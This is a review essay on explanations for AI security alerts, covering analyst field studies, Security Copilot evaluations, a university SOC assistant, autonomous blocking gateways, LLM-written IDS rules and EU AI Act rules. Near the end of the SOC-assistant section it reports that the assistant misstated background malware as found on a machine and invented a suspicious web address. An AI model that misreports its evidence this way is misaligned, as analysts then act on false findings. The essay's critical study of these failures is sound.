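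A system could reduce how much analysts have to read by offering explanations only when they need one. Zhong, Ni and Chen (2023), in *Predicting Analysts' Needs for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Cybersecurity Analysis*, designed a program to predict this need with a Bayesian network, which models how several factors affect one another's probability. They announced an experiment with 20 participants. Such a program could miss analysts who are confidently wrong, since they may need an explanation most but show the least sign of wanting one.

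### Operators of clouds and connected devices

No survey appears to cover what cloud or IoT operators want from an explained alert. The SANS surveys cover difficulties with cloud monitoring and how many SOCs monitor industrial devices, but these questions concern coverage and staffing. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied monitors industrial controllers as well as office computers, but they do not describe any of their six test alerts as coming from a controller.

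Analysts working in the cloud probably want local context too, but they would need different details. Participants in Norway wanted to know whether an address had appeared in earlier alerts. Cloud addresses are reassigned too quickly for that history to be reliable, so an analyst would need the history of the virtual machine or the account instead. The participants also asked where the sensor was placed, which in a cloud would include whether it belongs to the provider or the tenant.

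The interviews are harder to apply to households. A home user has no use for a catalogue of attack techniques or a list of related incidents. Advice on what to do next would be more welcome, since most people do not know how to isolate a camera from the rest of their network. But home users have fewer ways than a tier 1 analyst to check the advice, so the feature they would probably like best could also lead them to disconnect a harmless device.

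### Preferences and performance

Analysts know best whether they understand "swin" or ever open a chart during triage, and designers should believe them on such matters. But what analysts ask for may not improve their decisions. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, most of the information that analysts called missing was already there, so they needed a quicker way to find it.

Participants' confidence did not reliably match their performance either. One of the three weakest finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and felt very sure of the answers, but had not looked at the addresses or the log details. Another participant, who rated their own SOC skills as low, gave several correct explanations. The three strongest came from different jobs (IT support, networks and software development), but all compared several log fields and looked up machines in the asset database. In an interview, the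 fast, confident participant might well have asked for shorter, less detailed alerts, and a designer would have had no reason to doubt that advice.

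## What happened in working security teams

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied a team of 11 analysts at a large company. They used software to record how often the analysts opened explanations on ordinary shifts, which analysts may not remember in an interview. The researchers expected explanations to make the analysts more confident and more efficient, but the analysts hardly used them.

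The team had to decide whether suspicious files, such as PDFs, were malicious. A classifier already labelled each file malicious, benign or uncertain. Nyre-Yu and colleagues added a TreeSHAP chart of the ten features that had most influenced the label, and logged each time an analyst clicked on the chart or moved the cursor over it. In 79 days the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation.

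| | Before the new chart | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logs | 36 | 43 |
| Promoted alerts | 9 | 8 |
| An analyst opened an explanation | 2 | 2 |
| The analyst agreed with the classifier | 9 | 6 |

In the two remaining cases, the classifier gave an uncertain result for one file, and an analyst disagreed with its result for another, which was still under investigation.

The "before" column also includes explanations, because the team already had an older, clumsier display, so the logs cannot show what would happen without explanations. The published figures also leave out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, so they would not show whether the chart helped analysts dismiss false alarms, which is the most common decision in triage.

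Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the chart did not improve accuracy, but the logs record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether either was right. Even if the correct answers were known, 17 cases would be too few to settle the question. The times are also inconclusive, because analysts opened an explanation in only two cases in each period. Those cases took 85 minutes on average before the change and 724 after it, and one of the later ones stayed open for nearly a day.

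The evidence on trust is even weaker. The researchers sent the analysts a 16-question survey, but only one of the 11 answered, which is too few to show that the tools increased trust. Yet an earlier version of the paper, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), describes the tools in its abstract as "increasing trust". The 2022 abstract describes them as "intended to increase trust".

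### Why the chart went unused

The chart was inconvenient to reach. Analysts worked mainly in an incident-tracking system, which showed the classifier's verdict, but the chart was inside a folding menu in a separate file-scanning program. The researchers held a one-day training session, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the chart because they had missed the session.

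Its location is probably not the only reason, because analysts routinely opened the scanning program for other purposes. They also seemed to accept the classifier's verdicts already, and checking how a detector had reached its answer was not part of their job. Other security tools dealt with obvious malware automatically, so analysts mostly saw hard cases in which several detectors gave conflicting verdicts. Working out why a detector had given its verdict took longer than examining the file itself.

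This supports the view that people use an explanation when it makes checking easier. It may not fully apply to network alerts, because a flow record has no document to inspect. An analyst with only flow statistics might have more use for a chart, although looking up the device in the asset database could still be quicker.

The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in explanations. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them, whose work included finding wrong predictions, working out the right answers and choosing examples to add to the training data. An explanation could show them that the classifier needed a new feature or more examples of some kind. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations can help developers find shortcuts in the data.

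Even they found the chart incomplete, and all three wanted to see how confident the classifier was. The top ten features made up only a small part of the total score, and names such as "pdf text keyword view" meant little to anyone who had not built the model. The chart also did not show which part of the file had produced a feature, so analysts had to open another program to find out. These are three people's opinions, and the researchers did not test whether the chart helped them improve the classifier.

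The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the classifier's, while the analysts tended to agree with the classifier. If a maintainer trains the classifier on a verdict that an analyst took from it, the classifier can learn its own mistake as the right answer. Nyre-Yu and colleagues do not show that this happened, and maintainers sometimes redid the analysis themselves, which would help prevent it.

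### The earlier experiment on spam

Before the deployment, the Sandia researchers had tested explanations on people who were not analysts. For *Sage Advice?* (2021), Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge 80 emails each, half of them spam. Participants always saw a classifier's verdict, and sometimes also saw three or seven features with their SHAP values. The classifier was right 88% of the time for some participants and half the time for the others.

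The explanations did not make people more accurate overall. When the classifier missed a spam email, people were more likely to accept the mistake if they saw more features, especially with the more accurate classifier. This is particularly worrying because the researchers created the mistakes by reversing the classifier's verdict without changing the features or their values. The explanation for a missed spam email therefore still contained the evidence that had led the classifier to call it spam, which should have made the mistake easier for a careful reader to notice.

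The finding depends on few cases, since each person with the more accurate classifier saw only one missed spam email per display. But it is consistent with Bono's phishing trial, in which analysts often accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict that came with a rationale.

Stites and colleagues also write in their abstract that trust had the largest effect on the decision process. Participants with little trust in the classifier took longer to decide, but they were no more likely to reject its verdicts. Raising trust among these participants might have sped up their decisions without changing what they decided.

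### Two explanations that disagreed

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, had similar trouble with a tool for analysts who test software. Suh, Li and colleagues (*More Questions than Answers?*, 2024) added SHAP and LIME to a classifier that predicts whether a Python file contains machine learning. The tool highlighted the words that counted for or against the prediction. The researchers used both methods partly because they hoped the combination would be more reliable.

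SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the verdict while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. Earlier tests without people had also found such conflicts between the two methods. The conflicts confused users, and Suh and colleagues suggest that they could make people distrust the classifier, largely regardless of whether it was right. Users also found it tiring to go through highlighted words file by file, and some expected the explanations to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes.

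The highlights did help users ask good questions. One user asked whether the classifier should rely on words such as "def" and "print", which appear in almost any Python program. In a published example, the classifier gave a file called "uses_np_no_ml.py" an 87% chance of containing machine learning. The file's name suggests that it uses NumPy, a general mathematics library, but contains no machine learning. If the tool highlighted references to NumPy, a user could see the likely cause of the mistake.

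Suh and colleagues had not formally evaluated the tool. They based their account on demonstrations to sponsors and to people similar to the intended users. This evidence is useful for finding problems but cannot show how common they are. The US defence department funded the work.

### Agreement as a test of explanations

The Sandia researchers measured agreement with the classifier because they had no independent record of which files were malicious. Agreement alone can't show whether a verdict was correct or well reasoned. Moosmann and colleagues knew the cause of each alert in their exercise, so they could check both the verdicts and the reasons that 12 analysts gave. The analysts worked without AI but could see the output of other security tools, and some repeated that output as their reason.

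The analysts made 72 decisions, of which 60 (83%) were correct. The published figures for correct explanations vary between 31% and 39%, but they all seem to come from the same count of 22. This is 31% of all decisions and 37% of the correct ones. The 39% in the abstract matches 22 out of the 57 cases in which an analyst gave the right verdict and also wrote an explanation. (The results for individual analysts add up to 23, so there is a small error somewhere.)

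One of the verdicts counted as correct is also in doubt. Moosmann and colleagues counted the alert about Windows checking its internet connection as false, but describe it in a footnote as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from 83% to 75%.

The analysts gave 69 verdicts and skipped three cases. If the published answers are correct, a perfect detector would have disagreed with nine of those verdicts. The analysts' reasons were even less reliable. In 35 of the 57 explained cases, the reason was wrong or too vague. A researcher who judged explanations against these reasons would have marked down accurate ones and perhaps rewarded familiar but mistaken ones.

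The analysts may have understood more than they wrote, because they were short of time and had little practice at writing such explanations. The grading also required judgement, and the three graders initially agreed on 82% of their codes. Hilti, a maker of construction tools, funded part of the research. Despite these limits, agreement with analysts' written reasons is still a poor test of an explanation, even if the analysts know the cause but cannot put it into words.

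Seeing an AI's explanation can influence whether people agree with the AI, and researchers then count that agreement as evidence. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) evaluated a Microsoft agent that searches security incidents for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. The agent writes a new alert that describes the attack, lists the machines and accounts involved, and advises on what to do. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct.

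These customers could see the agent's own account of the attack when they graded it, so a convincing description of harmless activity could have raised the score. Tens of thousands of organisations use the agent, and those that sent grades may not be typical. The score was lowest, at 73%, for alerts about how an attacker first got in. Freitas and Gharib explain that early signs of an attack can look like harmless but unusual logins. To judge these alerts, an analyst often needs to know the employee's habits.

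They also ran a test with known answers, removing some of the alerts from ten complex incidents and asking experts to check whether the agent could recover the hidden activity. Using GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one customers had graded, the agent recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity, and 97% of its findings were correct. A persuasive description matters less here because the experts could compare it with the removed alerts. However, ten incidents is a very small sample, and both authors work for Microsoft. Neither test compared alerts with and without explanations.

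### Faster work with Microsoft's assistant

Studies of commercial assistants mostly measure time. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had started using Microsoft Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. All three authors worked for Microsoft. Across 95,522 incidents, they measured how long analysts took to resolve an incident after opening it.

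In the third month, organisations with Copilot resolved incidents about 30% faster than expected from the comparison group. There was no significant difference in the first two months. The third-month result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and when the researchers removed a minimum on incident times, it fell to 23% and was no longer significant. They acknowledge that they cannot show Copilot caused the difference. For example, an organisation with a growing security budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same year.

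They cite better evidence on speed from a randomised laboratory experiment by Edelman, Bono and others, in which people with Copilot completed security tasks 23% faster. Neither figure isolates the effect of explanations, because Copilot also summarises incidents, writes database queries, retrieves information about known attackers and recommends actions. Similarly, Bono's phishing trial tested verdicts and rationales together.

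Resolution time also does not measure whether analysts made the right decision, since some may have accepted Copilot's summary without checking it. The incidents in the 2024 study included alerts from Microsoft's products for cloud applications and logins, but Bono and colleagues do not report separate results for them, so the study provides little evidence about explanations for cloud alerts.

### An assistant in a university SOC

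The most detailed field evidence comes from a university SOC where two doctoral students worked as analysts while they built an assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork, with the assistant available to other analysts in the last four. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study, so the researchers had no commercial product to promote, though they were evaluating their own assistant.

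The assistant, called the Companion, uses a language model that runs inside the SOC. It looks up the addresses in an alert, finds the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's records but cannot change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

At first the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to rely on it because a language model could have made it up, and one analyst repeated every lookup by hand. In the first four weeks they used the Companion for three of the 108 alerts. The researchers then had the Companion attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Over the last four weeks of records, analysts ran about 48% of the SOC's alerts through it.

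This comes close to separating the effect of an explanation from that of the rest of the assistant, because the investigation stayed the same and only the evidence became easier to check. But there was no control group, and analysts were also getting used to the Companion while the researchers changed other parts of it. The screenshots also saved work, since analysts already attached such images to their own reports. Some analysts may have welcomed the screenshots for that reason and checked no more carefully than before.

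Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst kept it | Analyst changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 to benign, 2 to malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 to benign, 1 to uncertain |

Many of the changes show the value of local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain verdicts that became benign concerned a tunnelling service that makes a private device reachable from the internet. This looks suspicious on its own, but analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels. A network full of devices that the SOC does not manage is fairly similar to an IoT network, so explanations on an IoT network would probably need local knowledge too.

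Banstola and colleagues take the changes as a sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly, which is reasonable for its malicious verdicts. But analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts, where a mistake would mean a missed attack. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Nobody independently checked the answers, so we cannot tell from the study whether analysts relied on the Companion appropriately or too much.

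The reuse of text is also a doubtful measure of trust. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts became more comfortable trusting the Companion as they adapted it to their needs, based on evidence that they copied more of its text. But a revision that changed only the layout of the reports had a similar effect, perhaps because analysts had less to reformat. The typical overlap between the Companion's draft and the final report was 70% with the original layout and 94% with the revised one, although the second figure comes from only 15 alerts.

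The three most frequent users thought the Companion saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. One typically closed an alert in about eight minutes, having earlier estimated about 15 minutes without the Companion. Another typically took about ten minutes, having estimated 10 to 20. The third took 21 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine alert. Nobody had timed comparable alerts without the Companion. One analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which suggests it was useful but also that the analyst was getting less practice at working alone.

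Other research on language models in SOCs is also mixed. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical records and improving their writing, so they asked about the evidence more than about a detector's score. Banstola and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read.

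Even a genuine screenshot can support a wrong conclusion. One alert mentioned known malware only as background, but the Companion looked it up and reported it as if it had been found on the machine. A screenshot of that lookup would have shown a real page about the malware, but not that the malware was never on the machine. The analyst closed the alert as benign. In another case, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

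## Explanations when the system acts by itself

The assistant in the university SOC could read records but not change anything, so a wrong verdict did no harm until an analyst acted on it. Other systems block traffic, quarantine devices or deploy new detection rules on their own, so a wrong verdict can do harm before anyone reads the explanation. Operators of these systems make fewer decisions about individual alerts and more about which actions the system may take without approval and which to undo.

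### From judging alerts to setting limits

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI models, distinguishes mainly between approved and bounded autonomy. Under approved autonomy, the system prepares each action and a person approves it. Under bounded autonomy, a person decides in advance which reversible, low-consequence actions the system may take. The system then acts alone, but the person can stop it and later checks a sample of its actions.

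| When | What the operator decides | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | Which actions the system may take alone, and on which devices | Show what the detector relied on in past alerts |
| Before an action that needs approval | Whether to allow it | Expose a mistake before it does harm |
| After an automatic action | Whether to keep, narrow or undo it | Shorten a wrong block |
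| At a later review | Whether to change the limits or the detector | Keep the same mistake from recurring |

The explanation of an alert can prevent the first harm from that alert only at the approval stage, but it can also mislead the approver, as the chats did in the loan experiment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore requires approvers to form their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, which is a kind of cognitive forcing.

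An explanation may also be read as describing the wrong class. Khandan and colleagues present a SHAP chart in which a score falls from 0.18 to 0. They treat it as the score for harmless traffic, so they read the fall as strong confirmation of malware in an industrial system. But in their chart of a harmless flow, the score for harmless traffic starts from 0.579, and two SHAP charts of the same class would normally start from the same average. The first chart probably shows the score for another class, possibly malware, in which case the model was ruling malware out. Their system only recommends countermeasures, through a chatbot that draws on a catalogue of defences, so an operator would still have a chance to notice any mistake. They left user studies of the chatbot to future work.

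Setting the limits on a system's autonomy is hard because somebody has to decide when to relax them. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on network operations, proposes raising or lowering autonomy according to figures such as the system's success, rollback and override rates. The override rate has the same weakness as agreement with an IDS, since it falls both when the system improves and when operators stop checking. If explanations led operators to accept more wrong verdicts, the system would gain autonomy because of their over-reliance. The rollback rate has a similar problem, since a wrong block stays in place if nobody notices it. Checking a random sample of actions against the logs would provide a safer basis for changing the limits.

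### A gateway that blocks first and explains later

Tolay's framework for IoT gateways is the most detailed design for combining explanations with automatic blocking. A small program inside the operating system checks each arriving packet against a table of current restrictions, then lets it through, drops it or redirects it, without any machine learning. A second program collects flow statistics and computes a risk score. A controller then selects one of several pre-approved responses based on this score, the device's role and importance, recent alerts, local exceptions and the detector's confidence. If it selects a block, it writes the block and an expiry time into the table, and the small program applies the block to later packets.

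The responses, from mildest to strongest, are closer monitoring, a rate limit, a temporary block, and a request that other network equipment quarantine the device. For a critical device, such as a hospital monitor, the controller should use narrower and shorter restrictions or get a person's approval first.

SHAP or LIME can run in parallel with automatic detection and blocking. The explanation goes into the log and the administrator's alert, but the controller does not use it, so it can neither cause nor prevent an automatic block. After reading it, the administrator can confirm, narrow, extend or lift the block.

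Tolay gives delay as the reason for this order. The camera in the earlier example sends 900 connection requests a minute, or 15 a second. In tests by Awasthi and colleagues, generating each explanation on a Raspberry Pi took 71 to 125 seconds. If the gateway waited that long for an explanation before blocking the camera, the camera would send another 1,065 to 1,875 requests.

An explanation may come too late to shorten a block caused by a false alarm. Suppose the gateway blocks the thermostat for ten minutes because the manufacturer has moved its servers. The explanation arrives after one or two minutes, but at night nobody reads it until the block has expired. It can still help the next morning, because the thermostat will have contacted the same servers again and the gateway will probably have blocked it again. An administrator who sees "new destinations" in the explanation and finds out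 who owns the addresses can add them to the exceptions to stop the repeated blocks.

Rollback does not depend on the explanation. The controller lifts or narrows a restriction when it expires, an administrator overrides it, new evidence clears the device, or a rule protects the device. Because commands can fail, the controller then checks that the change took effect and logs it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording an administrator's decision separately from its technical result, since a firewall error can stop an approved block from taking effect. Without such a record, an analyst might read a convincing explanation of why the system blocked a camera and not know that the camera is still online.

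The framework has not been built yet. Tolay calls it a research agenda and reports no measurements, so its explanations, controller and rollback are untested. Tolay's earlier gateway defence (2025) ran in simulation and on a Raspberry Pi, but it used fixed rate limits without machine learning or explanations.

The added delay is therefore unknown, and the main measure Tolay proposes would capture only part of it, from when the risk score meets the controller's condition to when the restriction is in place. If the gateway summarised traffic once a minute, the camera could send up to 900 requests before this measurement began. Tolay lists the earlier steps as separate measurements, so readers of any future results would need to add these to the main measure to get the full delay.

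Jamshidi and colleagues timed a working gateway. Detection, transmission and a remote language model's answer together took less than 1.5 seconds, during which the camera would send about 22 requests. At that speed, a system could wait for the explanation before acting. But the figure doesn't include the time needed to block traffic, and a flood that fills the office's internet connection could delay the message to the language model.

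Attackers could also overload the gateway with alerts to explain. At the speed Awasthi and colleagues measured, a gateway that computes explanations one at a time can produce only 29 to 50 an hour. If an attacker sets off alerts faster than that, the queue grows and some blocks would expire before their explanations were ready. Tolay anticipates this and would explain only selected events, so an administrator may find a block without an explanation. One of the planned tests compares the gateway with and without explanations, measuring computing load, timing and support for reviewing events, but Tolay notes that it does not test whether the explanations are useful.

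### When a wrong block is cheap and when it is not

Suppose a detector flags two machines because both make unusually many connections to unfamiliar addresses. One is an office thermostat, and the other is a cloud provider's shared gateway, which sends the traffic of 400 customers to the internet under a single address. If the gateway alert is real, one customer's virtual machine is infected.

Assume that 9% of such alerts are real, as on the earlier network. A ten-minute block costs one unit for each device or customer that it wrongly disconnects, and an attack that continues until a person responds costs 20. (These costs are invented to show the reasoning.)

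| | Block at once | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, false alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Thermostat, real attack | 0 | 20 |
| **Thermostat, expected cost** | **0.91** | **1.8** |
| Shared gateway, false alarm | 400 | 0 |
| Shared gateway, real attack | 399 | 20 |
| **Shared gateway, expected cost** | **399.9** | **1.8** |

By the cost-based threshold described earlier, the system should block the thermostat at once, even though it will be wrong 91% of the time. This holds only for a short block. If the alert returns whenever the block expires, a false alarm costs six units an hour, so somebody has to read the explanation fairly soon. The decision also depends on what the thermostat does, since a false alarm would need a much higher cost if the thermostat controlled a vaccine store.

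Blocking the shared gateway is a mistake even if the alert is certainly real, because 399 innocent customers lose their connection. An explanation that only makes the provider more confident in the alert can't change this. The provider needs to know which customer's machine is responsible, and could then block that machine alone, causing about as much disruption as blocking the thermostat. This information would have to come from the provider's record of which customer used which connection, because a SHAP chart for the gateway's combined traffic would not contain it.

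The operator therefore needs to know what the action will do, as well as why the detector raised the alert. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design that tests each response on a simulated copy of the network before applying it, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only DNS server. Such a simulation could show that the 400 customers would be disconnected, which an explanation of the detector's score would not show.

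The same design lets the system act alone only if the action is reversible, and the analyst's ticket includes a script for undoing it. But the design counts cutting off a live session as reversible, in the sense that the network setting can be changed back. The script can restore the connection, but not an upload that failed halfway or a warning that a bedside monitor could not send, so the damage may be permanent.

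*Self-Healing by design* (2026) reserves high autonomy for systems that understand the organisation's situation and mission well enough to make high-stakes decisions. A detector whose only input is flow statistics does not meet that standard for the shared gateway, however accurate it is.

### Rules written by a language model

A new detection rule applies to all future traffic, so a bad one keeps causing errors until somebody removes it. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked experts whether they would use rules that a language model had written for Snort, a widely used signature-based IDS. They contacted 137 people and analysed the answers of ten. Eight of these were researchers, professors or doctoral students, and six had at most three years of experience, so the results are weak evidence about working SOC teams.

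The participants saw rules that DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model, had written, along with a map of the network, its known vulnerabilities and code that exploits them. They decided whether each rule was correct, rated their confidence and said how much an explanation helped them understand the rule. They then tried an interface for writing and testing rules, and filled in questionnaires.

They judged 37.5% of the rules correct, and in more than 70% of cases they would not have deployed the rule without changes. Many rules were so general that they would also match ordinary traffic. One rule detected file-sharing traffic, but its message described password guessing against a remote login service. Analysts would therefore see a false explanation with every alert the rule raised.

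The language model's own explanations scored about 3 out of 5 for usefulness, which is modest given that Di Filippo and colleagues had filtered out invented details and bad explanations before showing anyone the rules.

The ten participants' trust in letting the system suggest and deploy rules by itself averaged 2.00 out of 5, and seven of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Di Filippo and colleagues report an average of 4.30 for the need for human review. But the individual ratings they print for that question average only 3.20 and are identical to those for the next question, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The participants' comments do support human review. Most thought the human reviewer would be responsible if an approved rule missed an attack.

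Low trust in automatic deployment seems justified for these rules, although nobody tested them against recorded attacks. The automation is also fairly mild, since about 88% of the rules written for one of the test networks followed a generic pattern that only raises alerts. Deploying a bad rule of this kind would add unhelpful alerts but would not disconnect anyone.

It is less clear whether human review would catch the bad rules. On the smallest network, participants found fault with 70% of the rules, with an confidence of 4.0 out of 5. In the last and more complex case, they judged 60% correct, but their confidence was only 3.3. The rules may have been better there, or the faults harder to find. The four most experienced participants made 11 negative judgements out of 16, and found errors on large networks too. One of them asked for a test against recorded attack traffic, which would probably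 reveal more than an explanation. The same participant worried that reviewers would change their own approach to detection as they got used to the system.

### What the law requires and what remains advice

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern systems it classifies as high-risk, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Under Recital 55, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are part of the law's preamble, so they guide how courts interpret it but create no duties.

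The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding either. Among the accompanying examples, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as not high-risk an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions. The system only alerts security staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid.

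The example leaves unclear how the draft applies to a system that can disconnect a grid controller by itself. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft counts control of another system that performs a safety function as a protective function, but excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. An automatic blocker could fit both descriptions.

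The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the binding definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now means a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Read literally, the second part could cover software that might wrongly cut off a bedside monitor.

Connected products can also become high-risk in another way. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need to be assessed by an outside body. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document classed AI cybersecurity components of wireless devices as high-risk. The exclusion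 for grid monitoring may therefore not help the maker of a home router with a built-in detector, although the new definition could change that too.

The classification has little practical effect for now, because the 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under a more general duty, any organisation that uses AI professionally, including a SOC, must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it need not guarantee any particular level. This duty does not require an explanation with each alert.

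As Tolay summarises it, the 2020 baseline for connected devices from NIST, the US standards agency, covers device identification, secure configuration, access control, updates, data protection, awareness of a device's security state, and documentation. The list does not include explaining alerts, but device identification would let a system name the device in its explanations.

*SecODD* (2026) proposes stricter rules for systems that act. A system that carries out reversible containment would need a risk assessment, a human override, logs, rollback and controls on safety updates. The list does not include explanations. If such a system blocks the thermostat at three in the morning, the log shows when the block began and which version of the detector caused it, and somebody can lift it with the override. An explanation could help that person see which addresses to look up, but the thermostat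 stays offline until somebody uses the override or the block expires.
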